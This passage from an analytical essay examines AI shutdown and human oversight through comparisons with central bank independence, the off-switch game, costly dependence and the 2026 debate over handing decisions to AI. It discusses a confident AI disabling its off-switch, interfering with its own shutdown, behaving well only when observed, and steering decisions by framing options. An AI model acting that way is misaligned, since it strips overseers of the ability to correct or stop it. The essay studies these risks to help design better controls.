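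Rost's argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, so it applies only partly to today's systems. It is also weaker where results are easy to measure, since people can notice 10% inflation without understanding a central bank's forecasts. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results, but he warns that it might learn to influence the measures they use.

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks instead at expert government agencies, which also know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them. A judge who can't tell whether an agency's decision was correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. Caputo thinks AI systems could face similar requirements. Neither comparison is evidence about how AI systems behave, and most lessons from central banks are arguments by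 analogy.

### Why an AI might let people stop it

In Lohmann's model, a central bank gives way because it would rather concede a little than lose the whole decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a different reason for an AI to accept being stopped: the person with the switch may know something it doesn't. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

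Suppose the action is worth +4 to her with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is, and the robot does not.

- If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it waits, she stops the action whenever it is harmful, and the average result is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4.

The robot does best by waiting, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

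This depends on her judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 2.4 − 4.4p. Waiting is therefore better than acting only if p is below 5/11, or about 45%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the toddler switch it off.

The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the more reliable the human must be for the robot to wait for her decision. If it thinks there is a 95% chance that the action is good, waiting is better only if she makes mistakes less than about 6% of the time. At 99%, the limit is about 1.2%. A robot that is certain will wait only if it believes she never gets such decisions wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident system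 is hard to correct and an underconfident one gets little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The game is a weak foundation for controlling a very capable AI. As the AI's judgement improves relative to people's, it has less reason to wait, even if it still wants the best for them. The result also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her use of the switch. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Finally, the game assumes that the robot wants what is best for her, which developers have to achieve through training.

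Developers do try to train models to accept oversight. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine it, according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Whether such training would hold in a system capable of resisting is an open research question, as Rost notes. He considers three ways it could work:

1. The AI might genuinely value accepting correction, but this restates the problem of aligning it.
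2. Technical barriers might hold however capable it became, but nobody has demonstrated any at that level.
3. It might be too weak to get round its constraints, but then it would not be the highly capable system in question.

Rost also leaves open a further possibility, that an AI might conclude by its own reasoning that human trust is worth keeping.

### When stopping costs too much

So far, the person has lost nothing by switching the robot off. In practice she may lose a service she relies on. Even if she always judges correctly, she will then stop a harm of 5 only if she would lose less than 5 by switching the robot off.

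| Cost of shutdown | Does she stop the harmful action? | Result when the action is harmful | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Yes | −2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Yes | −4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | No | −5 | 0.4 |

If she would lose 6 by using the switch and 5 by allowing the harmful action, she lets the robot go ahead, even though the switch works, the robot is waiting for her answer and she knows the action is harmful. Waiting is then worth no more than acting at once, though nobody has broken a rule or resisted an order. There would be no shutdowns to count, just as Britain has no recorded overrides.

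Growing dependence can make a shutdown this harmful while the law stays the same. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system schedule its operations. In the first year the human schedulers still work there, and a shutdown would cause a harm of 1. The hospital then stops replacing schedulers who leave, cancels its old software, and takes on more patients than people could schedule by hand. Each step saves money, and nobody decides to give up the power to stop the system. But once a shutdown would cause a harm of more than 5, the hospital will tolerate a harm of 5 from the system, although its contract gives it the same rights as on the first day.

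VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* predicts this outcome for central banks. Its example is a hypothetical "Bank of England Bot" that performs well on 999 days out of 1,000. Officials come to trust the bot and have less reason to keep other contingency measures. When it does something unacceptable in a crisis, they turn to the kill switch and find that using it "might endanger critical systems". The column concludes that an AI with this much responsibility for financial stability needs a kill switch but probably won't get one.

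Dependence can also make people worse judges of when to stop a system. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas A. Smith considers machines whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. Following the advice may be sensible every time, but doing so over a career may erode the abilities that human control depends on, especially in institutions that ask people to justify themselves only when they depart from the advice. In the off-switch game with free shutdown, if the person's error rate rises from 10% to 50%, the value of waiting for her decision falls from 1.96 to 0.2, and even a well-meaning robot should then stop asking her.

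One can object that people depend on things because they work. Nobody wants a hospital to do without electricity just to stay in practice. If only 1% of the AI's actions were harmful, and the harm never exceeded 5, losing the ability to stop them would add an average harm of at most 0.05 per action. And even if shutting the AI down did a harm of 6, people would still use the switch to prevent a harm of 100.

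The objection is sound for systems whose worst failures are familiar and limited. It is less convincing for an AI whose worst failure nobody has seen, because people have to recognise a harm of 100 before they will accept a loss of 6 to prevent it. A shutdown that causes large losses has the same drawback as the Treasury's "nuclear option" of directing the Bank of England. It may deal with a catastrophe, but people will tolerate a lot of harm before they use it.

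### Where the comparison breaks down

Central banks decide slowly and in public. The Bank of England's rate-setters meet eight times a year and publish their votes, and their decisions take time to affect the economy, so a minister who disagrees has time to consult, argue and draft an order. An AI agent may finish a task, including any irreversible steps, before anyone looks at it. Oversight of fast agents therefore has to rely more on automatic limits and on approval before irreversible steps.

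Central bankers can't physically resist an override. They can make speeches, sue or refuse to resign, but when Iceland's parliament abolished Davíð Oddsson's post, he lost his job. An AI that controlled the computers it ran on might be able to interfere with its own shutdown. Rost argues that a formal override is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Central bank laws offer little guidance on this, because a bank's staff carry out a lawful order. The means of stopping an AI should not depend on its cooperation.

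The prospect of dismissal also influences how people behave, but it may not influence AI in the same way. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that people behave more reliably because they know their actions can affect their future. With an AI, "the response happens around the system", as people restrict or replace it after something has gone wrong. If so, the threat of shutdown won't make an AI more careful, whereas the threat of an override does change how the central bank behaves in Lohmann's model.

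An AI that did respond to the threat of shutdown might behave well only where people were watching, whereas a central bank that gives way to the government has to change a published interest rate. A long record without shutdowns would then be weak evidence that the AI shared its operators' aims.

AI is easier to correct than a central bank in one respect. A company can go back to an earlier version of a model, keep the newer version's weights and restart the newer version later, whereas dismissed governors rarely return.

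A shutdown is also a cruder remedy than a direction, which changes one policy and leaves the bank's other services running. The closest equivalents for AI are refusing one action, withdrawing one tool or returning to an older version. The US order against Fable 5 was aimed at foreigners but cut off everyone, which shows what can happen without a narrower option. People will use a small power sooner than a large one, so an operator who can only shut the whole system down will probably tolerate more problems before acting.

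The largest difference is the purpose of the limits. In *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, Kovner (2026) compares central bank independence to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before they sail past the sirens. Independence protects the promise of low inflation from the temptation of cheap money.

For AI, the obvious thing to promise is continuity of service, since customers who build a business on a model don't want to lose it. When people expect a government to override its central bank, expected inflation rises and does damage even if no override comes. Customers who expect that an AI may be shut down, by contrast, keep a second supplier or staff who can do the work by hand. These precautions cost money, but they also make a shutdown less disruptive. Contracts, notice periods and compensation can protect customers without making a dangerous system harder to stop.

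Limits on shutdown make more sense for an AI that does safety work. Suppose a company installs one to check other agents' code for sabotage. A manager with a deadline may be tempted to switch it off for a week, much as a minister is tempted to cut rates before an election. A rule that no manager can do this alone would help the company keep a promise it has made to customers or regulators.

Limits on a shutdown power can also protect against political abuse. If a government could close any model whose answers it disliked, developers might adjust the answers to avoid a shutdown, and the public would see no order. That is a reason to restrict what a government can compel, but not to stop companies or users from switching off their own systems.

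### Designing a power that people will use

Published triggers make a stop easier to carry out and to check. An engineer who halts a profitable agent because it has met a listed condition can justify the decision more easily than one who acts on a hunch. The letter against Fable 5, by contrast, gave no details of the danger, so other developers could not learn from it what to avoid.

But nobody can list every way an AI might go wrong, and a developer or a capable system could stay just short of a published threshold, as Lohmann's bank does. One solution is to require the operator to stop the AI after certain events, while leaving it free to stop for any other reason. Only a government's compulsory orders would need a closed list of triggers. A trigger also need not be proof of harm. In the formal model of *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), greater uncertainty about governance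 is never a reason to give an AI's recommendations more authority.

Time limits can apply to the AI's authority or to the order that stops it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes sunset clauses on AI decision-making, so that the authority ends unless people renew it. Rost describes a precedent in the Roman dictators, who could serve for no more than six months. Cincinnatus resigned sixteen days after his appointment in 458 BC, once the crisis had passed. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies, and renewing an AI's authority could also become a formality. If shutting the system down would do too much harm, people will renew its authority whatever they think of it.

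A time limit is harder to justify for an AI shutdown order than for a British override, because the Bank of England returns to a known objective when an override lapses. If a shutdown order lapsed, the system that caused the alarm would come back, whether or not anyone had repaired it. But without a limit, a government could keep a harmless model switched off through inertia. Requiring the government to justify continuing the order by a fixed date seems better than letting the order expire automatically.

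A prepared fallback directly lowers the cost of shutdown. In the example, cutting that cost from 6 to 2 raises the value of waiting from 0.4 to 1.6, so a fallback is worth having if it costs less than 1.2 per decision. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* also requires organisations to keep a workable fallback. Anthropic's other models stayed online during the Fable 5 ban, which presumably made the ban easier on customers.

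The main argument against a fallback is that an organisation pays for it every day and may never use it, while a competitor without one can charge less. Many companies will probably spend too little on fallbacks unless customers, insurers or regulators insist. A fallback can also fail when people need it, because a second model from the same developer may share the first one's flaw, and staff who no longer do the work will forget how to do it.

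Rehearsing a shutdown would show whether the fallback works. Central banks offer no example to copy, because a practice override would alarm investors. An AI operator can switch a system off at a quiet time, see what stops working, and learn roughly how much disruption a shutdown causes. That estimate matters because, in Lohmann's model, overrides happen when a bank misjudges how much an override would hurt the government.

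Rehearsals have drawbacks. A hospital can't safely switch off everything at once, and a Sunday drill shows only that people can use the switch, not that they would use it in a crisis with a lot of money at stake. Rehearsal still seems worthwhile, because the British, Canadian and Australian powers have gone unused for so long that nobody knows how they would work in practice, and AI operators can avoid that problem fairly easily.

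With central banks, each extra person who must agree makes an override less likely, which helps protect the promise of low inflation. With AI, it often makes sense to do the reverse and let one person stop a system but require several to agree before it restarts. But then a saboteur, or someone who panics, can stop it too. If the system runs a power grid, an unnecessary stop could be dangerous, and it would be safer to require two people to agree to a stop.

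The holder's interests also matter, because a company loses revenue when it stops its own model and a government may have political motives. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests a third kind of holder. If AI agents come to rely on payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT, cutting off their access could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". These networks already block illegal payments, so much of the required infrastructure exists. But the post goes too far in claiming that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale. Claude did not need financial access when it took unintended actions on government websites. Control over payments is therefore better as an additional safeguard than as the main one.

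The stated cause for a dismissal can be a pretext. When Donald Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, he wanted lower interest rates, but the dismissal letter was about mortgages. A government could likewise cite a security flaw when it really objects to a model's answers or the company's politics. Requiring reasons that a court can examine gives some protection, and Caputo notes that American agencies already have to give their true reasons, not justifications made up afterwards. But publishing the details of a security flaw may help attackers. A judge could examine them in private, though outsiders would then have to trust the judge.

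The Cook case also shows that someone must decide whether the agent keeps working during the dispute. The courts kept Cook in office, which was reasonable because she has only one vote in twelve on interest rates, and a governor who is wrongly kept out of office for years can't recover the votes she missed. An AI that may be dangerous should usually stop until the dispute is settled, because its developer can restart it later, but any harm it does may be permanent.

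A rule like that rewards governments that suspend an official and then delay the review. Nigeria's president suspended Lamido Sanusi four months before Sanusi's term ended, and he never returned to the job. An immediate stop therefore needs a review within days or weeks, rather than the nine months the US Supreme Court took to decide Cook's interim status. Where lives depend on an AI system, it may be safer to keep it running under close supervision until the review is over.

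### The November 2026 argument over handing decisions to AI

Shutdowns that are well rehearsed and cause little disruption help only if people want to stay in charge, and in November 2026 AI leaders argued in public over whether they should. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard on what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company and who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence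 existed.

On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees go further and believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that when statistics show the machine is safer than a human driver, insisting on driving becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI. Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

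Rival executives had already argued for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes AI governing society, which he distinguished from AI doing a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that Amodei thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job losses or to keep AI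 from developing more powerful systems by itself. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Not everyone accepted Amodei's reply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. But the remarks Axios quoted mostly concern particular kinds of decision, so they are compatible with the distinction Amodei draws.

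His distinction resembles the one between goal and operational independence, with people setting the goal and AI working out how to reach it. This is a respectable way to delegate, but it does not guarantee that the people who set the goal stay in control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI in organisations. A system that chooses which options managers see, and how to present the trade-offs, can gain real authority even if managers still sign off every decision. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. Amodei's line between governing and doing tasks would then blur without anyone having decided that it should.

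The comparison with self-driving cars also omits whether people can take back control. Safety statistics can justify letting the car drive, but they don't show whether its owner can still stop it or whether anyone in it remembers how to drive. People can hand over a decision and keep the power to take it back, as governments have done with interest rates, provided they keep maintaining the means to use that power.

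On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more concrete proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. This addresses Rost's worry, since his separate checks fail together only when the gap in ability is very large. But somebody would have to measure the gap, and each company would have to trust its rivals to stop at the same point.

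In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence. He thinks the alternatives to handing over control are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception that he knows of is not building superintelligence. This is plausible for an AI that people can no longer evaluate. But operators of today's systems can still often tell when something has gone wrong, and they can choose how hard it will be to shut those systems down.
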